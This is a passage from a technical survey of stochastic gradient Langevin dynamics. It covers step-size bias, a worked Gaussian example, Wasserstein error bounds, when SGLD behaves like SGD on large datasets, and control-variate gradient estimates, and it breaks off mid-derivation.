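With a fixed step size, every update follows the same random rule. Suppose two copies of the chain start at different points but use the same minibatches and injected noise. The injected noise cancels in the difference between them, and if the loss is bowl-shaped, the gradient steps pull the copies together. The chain therefore converges to the same distribution wherever it starts.

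Paulin and Whalley (2026) prove this in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*. They assume that the curvature of −log π lies between two positive numbers α and β in every direction. They also assume that the gradient error changes smoothly, so that for the same minibatch, the mean squared difference between its values at two points is at most C_G times the squared distance between the points. If ε is at most 2/β and at most 2α/(α² + 2C_G), the root-mean-square distance between the copies is multiplied by at most exp(−αε/4) at each step. The chain then has exactly one invariant distribution with finite variance and approaches it exponentially fast.

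The stationary distribution of fixed-step SGLD need not equal the target π. The continuous diffusion leaves π unchanged because its drift exactly offsets the spreading from the injected noise. A fixed-step chain follows the gradient only approximately, and its minibatches add a second source of spreading, so it converges to a different distribution.

### A Gaussian example with an exact answer

Vollmer and colleagues compute the mean and variance of this distribution for a simple posterior. The data points come from a Gaussian with unknown mean w and known variance σ², and the prior on w is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ₀². The SGLD update is then

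w′ = (1 − Aε)w + εB + √ε ξ.

Here A = ½(1/σ₀² + n/σ²) is the contraction rate, which is half the inverse posterior variance. B is the part of the drift that depends on the minibatch, and it equals n/(2σ²) times the average of the m points drawn.

Averaging both sides shows that the chain's mean converges to the average of B divided by A, which is exactly the posterior mean. This holds for every batch size and every step size below 2/A, beyond which the chain is unstable. Gradient noise averages to zero in this model, so it doesn't shift the mean.

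The variance does change. Each step multiplies the existing variance by (1 − Aε)², then adds ε from the injected noise and ε²Var(B) from the minibatch. The stationary variance v is the value at which these effects balance:

v = (1 − Aε)²v + ε + ε²Var(B), which gives v = (1 + εVar(B)) / (2A − A²ε).

The true posterior variance is 1/(2A). The extra term in the denominator, −A²ε, is the discretization error and would be there even with exact gradients. The extra term in the numerator, εVar(B), comes from gradient noise. It equals the noise ratio εV/4, because the scaled minibatch gradient has variance V = 4Var(B). Gradient noise therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + εV/4 in this model.

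Take n = 1,000 points with σ² = 1 and a sample variance of 1, and a flat prior. Then A = 500 and the posterior variance is 0.001. With minibatches drawn with replacement, Var(B) is n(n − 1)/(4m), and the formula gives these values:

| Batch size | Step size ε | Noise ratio | Stationary variance ÷ posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact gradient | 0.0001 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 200 | 0.0001 | 0.125 | 1.15 |
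| 10 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 3.59 |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 0.125 | 1.13 |

At a step size of 0.0001, SGLD overstates the posterior variance by about 3 percent with exact gradients and about 15 percent with batches of 200. With batches of 10, the variance is about 3.6 times its true value. These errors don't come from stopping too early, because each step removes 5 percent of the distance to the mean in all three cases, and the effect of the starting point fades quickly.

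The last row uses batches of 10 with a step 20 times smaller, which processes as many data points per unit of diffusion time as batches of 200 at the original step. The noise ratio is the same, and the discretization error almost vanishes. For a given amount of data processed, small batches with small steps are therefore slightly more accurate. They are also slower, because a computer can evaluate the gradients within a batch in parallel but must take steps one after another.

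For small steps, the relative error in the variance is about Aε/2 from discretization plus εVar(B) from gradient noise. Here the gradient-noise part is about n/m times as large as the discretization part, which is five times for batches of 200 and a hundred times for batches of 10. Sampling each batch without replacement changes the factor n − 1 in Var(B) to n − m. This lowers the overstatement of the variance from 15 to 13 percent for batches of 200 but hardly matters for batches of 10. Even then, gradient noise is the smaller source of error only when a batch contains more than half the data.

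Sekkat and Stoltz tested these predictions in simulations with 100 data points and very long runs at several step sizes. The relative error of the variance was linear in the gradient variance, with a slope proportional to the step size. Results for batches drawn with and without replacement fell on the same line, so the sampling method affected the error only through the gradient variance.

They repeated the test on a posterior for the centres of a two-component Gaussian mixture, using 200 data points. They measured the error as the area between the true and sampled densities of one centre. The error was again linear in the gradient variance, but only for errors below about 0.1, which required ε of at most 0.0002 for the batch sizes they tried. At larger steps, first-order predictions in ε no longer described the error.

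### The bias for a general target

The same reasoning gives the bias of the average of any smooth function f, to first order in ε. If the chain has reached its invariant distribution, the average of any function ψ(w) stays the same from one step to the next. As in the consistency proof, the expected change in ψ over one step is ε𝒜ψ plus terms of order ε², where 𝒜 is the generator of the Langevin diffusion. Gradient noise displaces the parameters by ε/2 times the gradient error, which contributes (ε²/8) tr(R∇²ψ) to the second-order terms, where R(w) is the covariance matrix of the minibatch estimate of ∇log π.

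Now choose ψ to solve the Poisson equation −𝒜ψ = f − π(f), where π(f) is the true average of f. The solution has a concrete meaning. If a diffusion starts at w, ψ(w) is the total amount by which f exceeds its true average, in expectation, before the diffusion forgets where it started. Since the average change in ψ is zero, the average of f − π(f) must equal the average of the second-order terms divided by ε. With the discretization terms included, the result is

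bias of f ≈ (ε/8) × average over π of tr[(Q + R)∇²ψ],

where Q(w) is the matrix of second derivatives of −log π. Q gives the discretization error and R gives the error from gradient noise.

In the Gaussian example, if f is the squared distance from the posterior mean, ψ is f multiplied by the posterior variance s². The formula then gives a bias of ε(1 + s²V)/4. For batches of 200, this is 15.0 percent of the posterior variance, while the exact value is 15.4 percent. If f is w itself, ψ is a straight line, so its second derivative is zero and so is the bias, which agrees with the exact result for the mean. On a skewed posterior, ψ is generally curved even for f = w, so the mean can be biased too.

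Vollmer and colleagues derived this expansion in one dimension, assuming that the chain has an invariant distribution. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler–Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved it in any dimension for every function with bounded slope. The proof requires −log π to be strongly convex only outside some ball, so the target may have several peaks. It also requires the gradient noise to have finite high moments. On a four-dimensional Gaussian mixture, the measured bias divided by the step size approached the predicted coefficient as the step size shrank.

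If the points in a batch are independent, R is proportional to 1/m, while Q doesn't depend on the batch. Larger batches therefore reduce the bias only to the level it would have with exact gradients. For some functions and targets, the contributions from Q and R have opposite signs. Ye and colleagues find that a variant of SGLD with no first-order discretization error is not always closer to the target than SGLD itself, so part of SGLD's accuracy can come from the two errors cancelling.

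### Why longer runs stop helping

A real run produces a finite number of samples, so its averages have random error as well as bias. Vollmer and colleagues combine the two in one bound. After K steps, the mean squared error of an average is at most

C(m) (ε² + 1/(Kε)).

The ε² term is the squared bias. The 1/(Kε) term is the variance, which is inversely proportional to the diffusion time Kε covered by the chain. The constant C(m) depends on the batch size, the target and the function, but not on K or ε. Like the consistency theorem for shrinking steps, the bound requires an energy function that controls the gradient and its noise. It also assumes that the chain's moments stay bounded.

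Additional steps reduce only the variance of the estimate. It converges to the average under the invariant distribution, and that average differs from the true one by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of steps, K.

In the Gaussian example, the bias soon limits accuracy. With batches of 200 and ε = 0.0001, the estimated posterior variance has a bias of 0.00015. If the posterior mean is known, the random error after K steps is about 0.0072/√K, which equals the bias after about 2,200 steps. Running the chain a hundred times longer reduces the total root-mean-square error by only about 30 percent. With batches of 10, the random error equals the bias after about 75 steps, less than one pass through the data.

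Vollmer and colleagues calculated such error curves for 1,000 data points and the same contraction of 5 percent per step. After the same number of steps, larger batches gave a smaller error. For the same number of passes through the data, small batches reduced the error faster at first, but their error levelled off at a higher value. They also searched numerically for the step size, batch size and run length that reach a given accuracy with the least computation. As the required accuracy increased, the best batch size grew towards the full dataset, and minibatches saved less computation compared with exact gradients.

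Small batches save the most computation when one needs the location of the posterior and not its width. For data drawn from the Gaussian model, Vollmer and colleagues showed that single-point batches can estimate the posterior average of w² with an error that tends to zero as n grows, using total computation that grows only slightly faster than n. With exact gradients, it grows almost as fast as n². However, the posterior variance also tends to zero as n grows, so a small absolute error can still be a large fraction of it. When they required the error to be small relative to the posterior variance, computation grew with the same power of n for SGLD and for exact gradients.

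If the run length is known in advance, one can choose the step size to balance bias and variance. The sum ε² + 1/(Kε) is smallest at ε = (2K)^(−1/3), where the mean squared error is of order K^(−2/3) and the root-mean-square error is of order K^(−1/3). Teh and colleagues proved the same rate for the best decreasing schedule.

The two rates agree because the best decreasing schedule spends most of its time near the best fixed step. With steps proportional to k^(−1/3), the step size shrinks by a factor of only 1.26 over the second half of any run and ends at the same order of magnitude as the best fixed step for a run of that length. So a decreasing schedule doesn't require deciding in advance when to stop, while a run with a fixed step has to start again with a smaller step if the bias turns out to be too large.

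### How far the whole distribution is from the target

The bias formula gives the error for one function at a time. The Wasserstein-2 distance compares the whole distribution of samples with the target, and it also controls the error in averages of functions that grow quadratically, such as a quadratic loss. In Dalalyan and Karagulyan's bound, gradient noise contributes a term proportional to √ε to this distance. Paulin and Whalley (2026) write in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient sampling methods via Gaussian convolution inequalities* that simulations usually show a bias that falls at least in proportion to ε.

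The √ε comes from how the older proofs compare SGLD with the exact-gradient chain. These proofs use the same injected noise for both chains, so after one step the chains differ by the full displacement from the gradient error, which is proportional to ε. Each displacement's influence lasts for about 1/(αε) steps, where α is the smallest curvature. The displacements are independent and have mean zero, so they accumulate like a random walk, and their total is of order ε × 1/√(αε), or √(ε/α).

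The two chains can use different injected noise, though, because only the distribution of the total noise matters. The sum of a large Gaussian and a small independent error is very close to a Gaussian. If the gradient error is Gaussian with variance V in one dimension, the total noise has standard deviation √(ε + ε²V/4), or approximately √ε(1 + εV/8). It can therefore be a slightly rescaled copy of the exact-gradient chain's noise, which leaves a difference of order ε^(3/2) per step instead of ε. The accumulated difference is then of order ε.

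Paulin and Whalley's inequalities extend this idea to errors that aren't Gaussian. One of them bounds the Wasserstein-1 distance, which averages the distance moved instead of its square. Adding an independent error with mean zero to a Gaussian with variance s in every direction moves the distribution by at most the mean squared length of the error divided by √(2πs). With s = ε and an error proportional to ε, the bound is again of order ε^(3/2). Paulin and Whalley first applied the inequalities to a version of Langevin sampling with momentum, then to SGLD itself.

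For SGLD, under the curvature and smoothness assumptions above, Paulin and Whalley prove that

√α × (distance to target) ≤ 6εβ√d + min(εσ₄²/4, √ε σ₂).

Here d is the number of parameters, σ₂² is the mean squared length of the gradient error, averaged over the target, and σ₄⁴ is the same average of the length's fourth power. The first part of the bound is the discretization error, and the minimum is the contribution of gradient noise. That contribution is of order ε when the fourth moment is finite and of order √ε when only the variance is finite. No bound of order ε holds for all noise distributions with the same finite variance.

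SGLD also needs fewer steps to reach a given accuracy when the gradient-noise error is of order ε. Halving the permitted distance roughly doubles the number of steps when the fourth moment controls the error, and roughly quadruples it when only the variance does.

In the Gaussian example, the left side is the distance measured in posterior standard deviations. For batches of 200 at ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.82, with 0.6 from discretization and about 0.22 from gradient noise, while the true distance is about 0.07. The theorem gives the right dependence on the step size, but its constants are too large for the bound to be useful in choosing one. For batches of 10, the √ε alternative is smaller than the order-ε one, at 3.2 against 4.3. In one dimension with Gaussian noise, the order-ε alternative becomes smaller only when the noise ratio drops below 4/3.

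Li and Wang (2022), in *A sharp uniform-in-time error estimate for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, had already obtained error estimates of order ε in the Wasserstein and total variation distances. Paulin and Whalley, who make weaker assumptions about the noise, note that Li and Wang's proof needs bounded gradient errors, smoothness of every minibatch gradient and a starting distribution close to the target.

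Ye and colleagues give an exact limit for the Wasserstein-1 distance, not just an upper bound. As ε tends to zero, the distance divided by ε approaches the largest first-order bias of any function with slope at most one. When this limit isn't zero, the error shrinks in proportion to ε, so no proof could establish a higher order for ordinary SGLD.

None of these results covers the two-parameter loss u²v² with a Gaussian tether. If t multiplies the loss and γ is the strength of the tether, then at the point u = v = r, the curvature of −log π in the direction that increases u and decreases v equally is γ − 2tr². This is negative for large r, so −log π isn't strongly convex outside any ball. A fixed-step chain for this target has no invariant distribution, because a rare large jump eventually makes it diverge. In a run of ordinary length, the chain can settle temporarily into a distribution near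 its starting point, but none of these results bounds how far that distribution is from the target.

### When gradient noise makes the chain irreversible

Gradient noise can also change how the chain moves after it reaches its invariant distribution. The exact Langevin diffusion is reversible in that distribution, meaning that its path has the same statistics forwards and backwards. It therefore crosses between any two regions equally often in each direction, a property called detailed balance. Gradient noise can break this balance, so that the chain may move round a loop more often in one direction than the other even while its probability density stays constant.

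To see when this happens, treat the gradient noise as part of the diffusion. To first order, SGLD with covariance R(w) behaves like

dw = ½∇log π dt + D(w)^(1/2) dB, with D(w) = I + εR(w)/4.

A density ρ without circulation must satisfy ∇log ρ = D⁻¹(∇log π − ∇·D), where ∇·D is the vector of row-wise divergences of D, so the right side must be the gradient of some function. This always holds in one dimension, but it usually fails in two or more dimensions when R varies with position, because the noise then distorts the drift differently at different points.

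A constant R can also cause circulation if its main directions don't line up with those of the curvature. In a regular model that fits its data, R is nearly proportional to the curvature near the peak, so the circulation comes mostly from changes in R across the posterior.

Zhu, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics*, measured this effect using the entropy production rate. This rate measures how easily, per unit of time, one can tell a path of the chain from its reversal, and it is zero exactly when the process is reversible. To estimate it, they trained neural networks on recorded SGLD paths to learn the invariant density, the noise, and the reversible and irreversible parts of the drift.

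Their first test was a least-squares problem with 66 equations and 12 parameters. Its gradient noise depends on position because each data point's gradient is proportional to its residual, the amount by which the current parameters miss that point. The second test, with two signals and four parameters, was independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into their sources. They ran 500,000 chains of 1,000 steps for the first problem and 200,000 for the second, at each of several batch sizes.

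In both problems, the entropy production rate fell as the batch size grew and then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues attribute the levelling off to limited numerical precision. They found that the distance between the invariant distributions with minibatch and full-data gradients followed a similar curve. They propose using the entropy production rate to choose the batch size, since one can estimate it from the sampled paths without knowing the target distribution. A simpler check, comparing the distributions at successive batch sizes, was sometimes misleading.

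The comparison distribution in these experiments came from full-data gradients at the same step size, so the measured distance excludes discretization error. The method also needed hundreds of thousands of paths for problems with at most 12 parameters, so in this form it is impractical for a neural network.

A low entropy production rate doesn't guarantee accurate samples either. If the gradient noise has the same variance at every point and in every direction, the density without circulation is π^(1/(1+r)), where r is the noise ratio. The chain is then reversible, but it samples a flattened version of the target. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with batches of 10, the approximating diffusion has zero entropy production, but the chain's variance is 3.6 times too large.

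## When does SGLD behave like plain stochastic gradient descent?

At n = 1,000 with batches of 10, SGLD's variance is 3.6 times that of the one-dimensional Gaussian posterior. If the dataset grows to a million points while the batch size stays at 10 and the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the ratio rises to about 2,600. Removing the injected noise, which turns SGLD into ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), would then change the chain's variance by only 0.04 percent.

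In *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) describe step sizes proportional to 1/n as the current practice and analyse how they affect the invariant distribution.

### The 1/n rule

The log-posterior is a sum over n data points, so its curvature grows in proportion to n. An exact-gradient chain is stable only if ε is below 4 divided by the largest curvature, so the largest stable step shrinks like 1/n. Users who want the fastest stable chain therefore scale ε as 1/n.

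Writing the step size as ε = 2κ/n and leaving out the prior turns the SGLD update into

w′ = w − κ∇L_m(w) + √(2κ/n) ξ.

The first two terms are a step of SGD on the average loss with learning rate κ. Only the injected noise depends on the dataset size n, and it shrinks as n grows. The minibatch noise stays the same, because the gradient of a batch of 10 is equally noisy whether the batch comes from a thousand points or a million.

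In one dimension, let J be the curvature of the average loss and C the variance of the single-point gradients at its minimum. The noise ratio is κnC/(2m), which grows in proportion to n, and the stationary variance is

v = [1/(nJ) + κC/(2mJ)] / (1 − κJ/2).

The first term in the brackets is the posterior variance and falls like 1/n. The second comes from gradient noise and doesn't contain n. The denominator is the discretization error, which inflates the variance by the same percentage at every n. With J = C = 1, κ = 0.05 and batches of 10, the formula gives:

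| Data points n | Posterior variance | SGLD variance | SGD variance | SGLD ÷ posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0128 | 0.0026 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | 0.0026 | 3.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0027 | 0.0026 | 26.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 257 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 2,565 |

Minibatch gradient noise and the injected Langevin noise contribute equally at n = 2m/(κC), which is 400 here. A larger learning rate lowers this value of n. If C = J, as in a regular model that fits its data, and κ = 1/J, gradient noise exceeds injected noise once the dataset holds more than two batches.

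### How close SGLD stays to SGD

Brosse and colleagues prove a version of this for models with any number of parameters d. They assume that each data point's negative log-likelihood is convex and has bounded second, third and fourth derivatives. They also assume that the full −log π is strongly convex, with curvature of at least α in every direction, and that α grows in proportion to n. This growth in α makes the posterior concentrate around a single point, with a width of order 1/√n.

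If ε is at most 2 divided by the bound on the curvature of −log π, then after K steps of both algorithms

(distance between SGLD and SGD)² ≤ (1 − αε/2)ᴷ × (initial distance)² + 2d/α.

The distance is again the Wasserstein-2 distance. We can prove the bound by running SGD and SGLD with the same minibatches, so that only the injected noise separates them. Each step adds εd to their mean squared distance and removes at least a fraction αε/2 of it. These two effects balance at a mean squared distance of 2d/α, which does not depend on the step size ε. The convexity of every data point's loss guarantees that a shared minibatch never pushes the two runs apart.

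Since α grows like n, the long-run distance is at most of order √(d/n). Nemeth and Fearnhead warn that Wasserstein distances change with the units of the parameters, so a small value means little without a scale for comparison. The natural scale for a sampler is the width of the posterior, which is also of order √(d/n). For a round Gaussian posterior, the bound is 1.4 times the posterior's root-mean-square width, so it exceeds the distance from the posterior to a single point at its mean.

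The theorem therefore doesn't prove by itself that SGLD fails. It also holds with exact gradients, where SGD becomes gradient descent and stops at the minimum, while the Langevin chain samples the posterior almost correctly. The chain and gradient descent are then about one posterior width apart, which is within the bound. "Behaves like SGD" is informative only when SGD's fluctuations are much wider than the posterior, and it describes the chain on that larger scale. The bound on the distance between the exact-gradient chain and the posterior is also of order √(d/n), but it has an extra factor of √κ, so a smaller learning rate makes it small compared with the posterior's width.

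The true distance between SGLD and SGD can be much smaller than the bound. In the table's example at n = 100,000, their standard deviations differ by about 0.0001, while the posterior standard deviation is 0.003. The difference is small because the noise SGLD adds has little variance compared with the variance SGD already has.

### How far SGLD ends up from the posterior

Brosse and colleagues show the failure in Bayesian linear regression with one parameter, where yᵢ has mean wxᵢ and known variance. SGLD has exactly the right mean in this case, and the distance between two distributions with the same mean is at least the difference between their standard deviations. As n grows, the posterior's standard deviation tends to zero, but SGLD's does not under the 1/n rule with a fixed batch size, so the distance between them stays above a positive constant.

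This lower bound requires the single-point gradients to differ at the minimum. If the model fits every point exactly and the prior is flat, those gradients are all zero there, so C = 0 and the constant in the bound is also zero.

The exact variance in this model separates the sources of noise. Let Λ be the inverse posterior variance, V₀ the variance of the scaled minibatch gradient at the minimum, and T the variance of the minibatch's estimate of Λ. Then

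v = (1 + εV₀/4) / (Λ − (ε/4)(Λ² + T)).

The 1 in the numerator represents the injected noise. The term with V₀ is additive gradient noise, which is present even at the minimum because different data points have different best-fitting parameters. The term with T is multiplicative gradient noise, which grows with distance from the minimum because curvature varies between batches. Removing the 1 gives the expression for SGD.

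Under the 1/n rule, only the additive noise prevents the variance from shrinking. Multiplicative noise changes the denominator of the variance by a fixed proportion, so it inflates the variance by a fixed percentage. With standard Gaussian inputs xᵢ, residuals with variance 1, a learning rate of 0.05 and single-point batches, this increase is about 5 percent. Multiplicative noise has a larger effect on stability, lowering the largest usable learning rate from 2 to 2/3. Control variates remove the additive noise by subtracting each data point's gradient at a fixed reference point.

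For other models satisfying the assumptions, Brosse and colleagues obtain matrix versions of this formula as approximations for small κ. The covariance of SGLD is of order κ instead of 1/n. The mean goes wrong too. A stationary chain must have an average gradient of zero, and expanding the gradient around the minimum w* in one dimension gives

mean of the chain − w* ≈ −(L‴/(2L″)) × v,

where the derivatives are those of the average loss at w*. For the posterior, v is of order 1/n and so is the shift. For SGLD the shift stays at order κ. If L‴ = L″ and v = 0.0026, the mean is off by 0.0013, which is already more than one posterior standard deviation at n = 1,000,000.

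### Logistic regression and Covertype

Brosse and colleagues tested the prediction about the mean on simulated logistic regression with two parameters. They generated 100,000 data points and ran the algorithms on ten subsets ranging from 100 to 100,000 points. They used the largest step size their theorem allows, so gradient noise was about as strong as the theory permits. They started each chain at an estimate of the minimum and averaged the results over 100 chains.

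With exact gradients, the distance between the chain's mean and the minimum fell in proportion to 1/n, but for both SGLD and SGD it levelled off at a constant. The number of steps in each run was two divided by the step size, or about 25,000 for the largest dataset and only about 25 for the smallest, so the evidence is better for large datasets. The paper also acknowledges that logistic regression satisfies the strong-convexity assumption only if the parameters stay in a bounded region.

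In their second experiment, Brosse and colleagues again fitted a logistic regression, with ε = 2/n, this time to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points from Covertype, a standard classification dataset. The measured variance of the scaled minibatch gradient grew like n² for SGLD and SGD, as the theory assumes, and like n with the control variate. At large n, SGLD and SGD predicted held-out data about equally well, and both did worse than the chain with the control variate. The experiment doesn't measure the distance to the posterior, because the exact-gradient chain was left out as requiring too much computation.

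### Smaller steps or larger batches

Gradient noise can be kept in proportion by shrinking the step faster than 1/n, by letting the batch grow, or by doing both. Suppose ε is proportional to n^(−s) and m to n^b. The noise ratio εn²C/(4m) then changes like n^(2−s−b), so it stays constant when

s + b = 2.

Brosse and colleagues derive this condition from Dalalyan and Karagulyan's Wasserstein bound. To meet it, one can use a fixed batch size with steps proportional to 1/n², a fixed fraction of the data in each batch with steps proportional to 1/n, or something in between. In the example at n = 1,000,000, reducing the noise ratio from 2,500 to 0.125 requires either batches of 200,000 at the same step size or steps 20,000 times smaller with batches of 10.

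Every combination with s + b = 2 requires about the same amount of computation. The posterior variance is of order 1/n, so the diffusion needs a time of order 1/n to become nearly independent of its starting point. That takes n^(s−1) steps of n^b data points each, or n^(s+b−1) = n data points in total. One independent sample therefore takes a fixed number of passes through the data, up to logarithmic factors. A constant noise ratio still leaves the variance too large by a constant factor. That factor approaches one only if s + b exceeds 2, and the number of passes then grows with n.

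Exact gradients also need a fixed number of passes. In the one-dimensional model with C = J, exact gradients with large steps need the same 1/(2r) passes per independent sample as small batches with tiny steps, if both overstate the variance by a small fraction r. Paulin and Whalley measure error relative to the posterior's width, and their bound on the number of steps implies that computation grows linearly with n for both methods. Under the 1/n rule, small batches seem to need less computation only because they produce a wider distribution.

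Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They study how much computation it takes to estimate the average of a function with bounded slope to within a root-mean-square error δ. Ignoring logarithms, exact gradients require computation of order 1/δ³ when n is below 1/δ² and n/δ above it. With small batches, SGLD requires about 1/(nδ⁴) in the first case and 1/δ² in the second, so it needs less computation once n exceeds roughly 1/δ. When n is above 1/δ², the computation SGLD needs hardly depends on the batch size m until m reaches about 1/δ, and then grows in proportion to m. An earlier analysis by Nagapetyan and others found no dependence on batch size, which Majka and colleagues attribute to bounds that were not sharp enough.

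These amounts of computation are for a given absolute error, the measure by which small batches also saved the most computation in Vollmer and colleagues' Gaussian model. Once n exceeds 1/δ², the permitted error is larger than the posterior's width. The formula for exact gradients also includes a discretization bias proportional to the step size, whatever n is. In the Gaussian example this bias is a fraction of the posterior's width, so it shrinks as n grows, and exact gradients need less computation than the formula implies. Majka and colleagues also need a stronger assumption than Brosse and colleagues, that every data point pulls the parameters inward at a minimum rate.

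### Which noise survives in a large dataset

A different analysis drops convexity and looks only at the neighbourhood of one critical point. Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, let the dataset, the step size and possibly the batch size change together. They magnify the region around the critical point as n grows and speed up time to match. The path of the chain then converges to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a diffusion with a linear pull towards a centre and constant noise. Which noise remains in the limit depends on s + b:

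| Scaling | Noise that survives | Width of the samples | Passes per independent sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| s + b < 2 | gradient noise | n^(−(s+b−1)/2), wider than the posterior | falls as n grows |
| s + b = 2 | both | n^(−1/2), with the wrong covariance | constant |
| s + b > 2 | injected noise | n^(−1/2), matching the posterior | grows with n |

Brosse and colleagues found the same boundary. Their case, with step sizes proportional to 1/n and a fixed batch size, has s = 1, just outside Negrea and colleagues' theorem, which requires s > 1. As s approaches 1, the predicted width approaches a constant, which agrees with the convex theory.

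On the boundary, the covariance of the samples is Q/n, where Q solves

JQ + QJ = 2I + (εn²/(2m)) C.

Here J is the curvature matrix of the average loss, C is the covariance matrix of the single-point gradients and I is the identity. If the model fits the data, C = J and the solution is Q = J⁻¹ + (εn²/(4m)) I. The posterior term J⁻¹ has large variance in flat directions and small variance in steep ones, but gradient noise adds the same variance in every direction.

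A chain can behave like SGD in some directions and like a Langevin sampler in others. Gradient noise dominates the injected noise wherever the curvature of the average loss exceeds 4m/(εn²), which is 2m/(κn) in terms of the learning rate. With n = 100,000, κ = 0.05 and batches of m = 10, the threshold is 0.004. In flatter directions, most of the spread comes from the injected noise.

### SGD as an approximate sampler

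Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, propose leaving out the injected noise and tuning SGD so that gradient noise alone produces the right spread. The learning rate, batch size and preconditioner together determine how close SGD's stationary distribution comes to the posterior. In one dimension, a learning rate of 2m/(nC) gives the correct variance to leading order, where m is the batch size, n is the number of data points and C is the variance of a single example's gradient. In several dimensions, C is a covariance matrix, and a single learning rate isn't enough because SGD's stationary distribution is round in a well-fitting model and the posterior usually isn't. Multiplying the gradient by C⁻¹ gives the stationary distribution the same shape as the posterior.

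Multiplying by J⁻¹ instead gives the covariance J⁻¹CJ⁻¹/n, which is how much the best-fitting parameter would vary from one dataset to another. It equals the posterior covariance if the model is correct and remains a valid measure of uncertainty if it isn't. Negrea and colleagues argue that gradient noise can be useful for this reason. SGLD with the same preconditioner produces samples whose covariance is a weighted sum of the two, with weights set by the step size.

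Their experiments compare these predictions with real chains. One fitted a logistic regression to a million records of airline delays. SGLD without a preconditioner mixed slowly and gave the wrong uncertainty for some parameters, while chains with a preconditioner behaved as predicted. Another fitted a deliberately wrong Poisson model with 25 parameters to 150,000 flights, and the chains without a preconditioner diverged at comparable step sizes. For SGLD preconditioned with J⁻¹, the theory predicts 2 passes per independent sample, and the measured values in the three experiments were 2.2, 2.3 and 3.0. The least accurate prediction was for SGD without a preconditioner on the airline data, with 480 passes predicted and 150 measured.

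Negrea and colleagues also correct a claim by Mandt and colleagues that, under certain conditions, averaging the SGD iterates over one pass through the data gives one posterior sample. The claim is based on only the leading term of the average's variance. For a preconditioned chain whose individual iterates have the posterior's spread, Negrea and colleagues' fuller formula shows that the variance is 57 percent of the leading term after one pass and 94 percent after eight. In their simulation, the leading term described averages over eight passes well but failed for averages over one pass.

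Limits of this kind can show that a tuning is bad but not that it is good, because they don't indicate how large n must be. Wang, Kasprzak and colleagues (2025) partly address this for models with one parameter in *Quantitative Error Bounds for Scaling Limits of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*. With steps on the boundary s + b = 2, their bound on the error of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck approximation shrinks roughly like √(m/n) for a fixed number of passes, but grows with the sixth power of that number. After ten passes with single-point batches, the bound drops below one only when n exceeds about 10¹², even if its unspecified constant is one. They suspect that the true dependence on the number of passes is close to linear.

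### Where convexity matters

The bound on the distance between SGLD and SGD needs convexity because it holds for any starting points and any length of time. With several minima, the injected noise could send SGLD into a different basin from SGD, and nothing would bring the two back together. The lower bound uses linear regression, whose loss is convex. The noise ratio grows because of the n² in the variance of the scaled gradient, so its growth doesn't require convexity and occurs at any parameter where the single-point gradients differ.

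Negrea and colleagues' path limit doesn't need convexity, but it is local. The chain must start close to the critical point, and the limit describes it only for a fixed stretch of rescaled time, so it doesn't cover rare moves to another minimum. The stationary covariance also requires that curvature be positive in every direction and that the chain's invariant distributions not lose probability to infinity as n grows.

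A singular model violates both that last requirement and the concentration that Brosse and colleagues assume. One example is the regression model with output uvx, where the inputs and residuals have variance 1 and the response does not depend on x. As n grows, the posterior concentrates on the two axes of the (u, v) plane instead of at a point. At (0, v), the average loss has curvature v² in the u direction, and the gradients from individual data points also have variance v² in that direction. The noise ratio there is κnv²/(2m).

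At n = 100,000, κ = 0.05 and batches of 10, this ratio exceeds one where |v| is above 0.063. Farther out along that arm, u fluctuates as it would under SGD, with a variance of about κ/(2m) = 0.0025. Near the centre of the cross, the gradient noise is small and the injected noise dominates. Tempering lowers the ratio at every point but leaves it proportional to v² along the arm.

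## How can gradient noise be reduced or corrected?

Larger batches and smaller steps both reduce gradient noise, but with either one, the number of passes through the data needed for each accurate independent sample doesn't fall as the dataset grows. Other methods try to reduce the number of passes, either by replacing the minibatch gradient with a less noisy estimate of the full-data gradient or by keeping it and compensating for its noise elsewhere in the algorithm.

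### Subtracting the gradient at a reference point

A control variate is a quantity with a known average that one subtracts from a noisy estimate to cancel part of its noise. Suppose we want the average weight of a thousand people but can weigh only ten, and we have everyone's weight from last year. The average of the ten new weights depends heavily on whom we pick. A better estimate is the average change in those ten people's weights since last year, added to last year's average over all thousand. This estimate is also right on average, and it varies little if people's weights have changed little. If X is the original estimate and Y is the control variate, the corrected estimate X − Y + (average of Y) has variance Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y), so subtracting Y helps whenever its covariance with X exceeds half its own variance.

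In SGLD, the gradients at a fixed reference parameter ŵ play the part of last year's weights. Let gᵢ(w) be the gradient of −log p(xᵢ | w). One pass through the data gives the sum of all gᵢ(ŵ). Each later step then estimates the gradient of the total loss as

Σ gᵢ(ŵ) + (n/m) Σ [gᵢ(w) − gᵢ(ŵ)],

where the first sum runs over the whole dataset and the second over the minibatch. This estimate replaces n∇L_m(w) in the SGLD update. Brosse and colleagues analyse the version in which ŵ is the mode of the posterior, and call it SGLD fixed point. Each step needs the gradient of every point in the batch at two parameters, which doubles the computation.

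Linear regression shows which noise disappears. If yᵢ has mean wxᵢ and variance 1, then gᵢ(w) = xᵢ(wxᵢ − yᵢ), and

gᵢ(w) − gᵢ(ŵ) = xᵢ²(w − ŵ).

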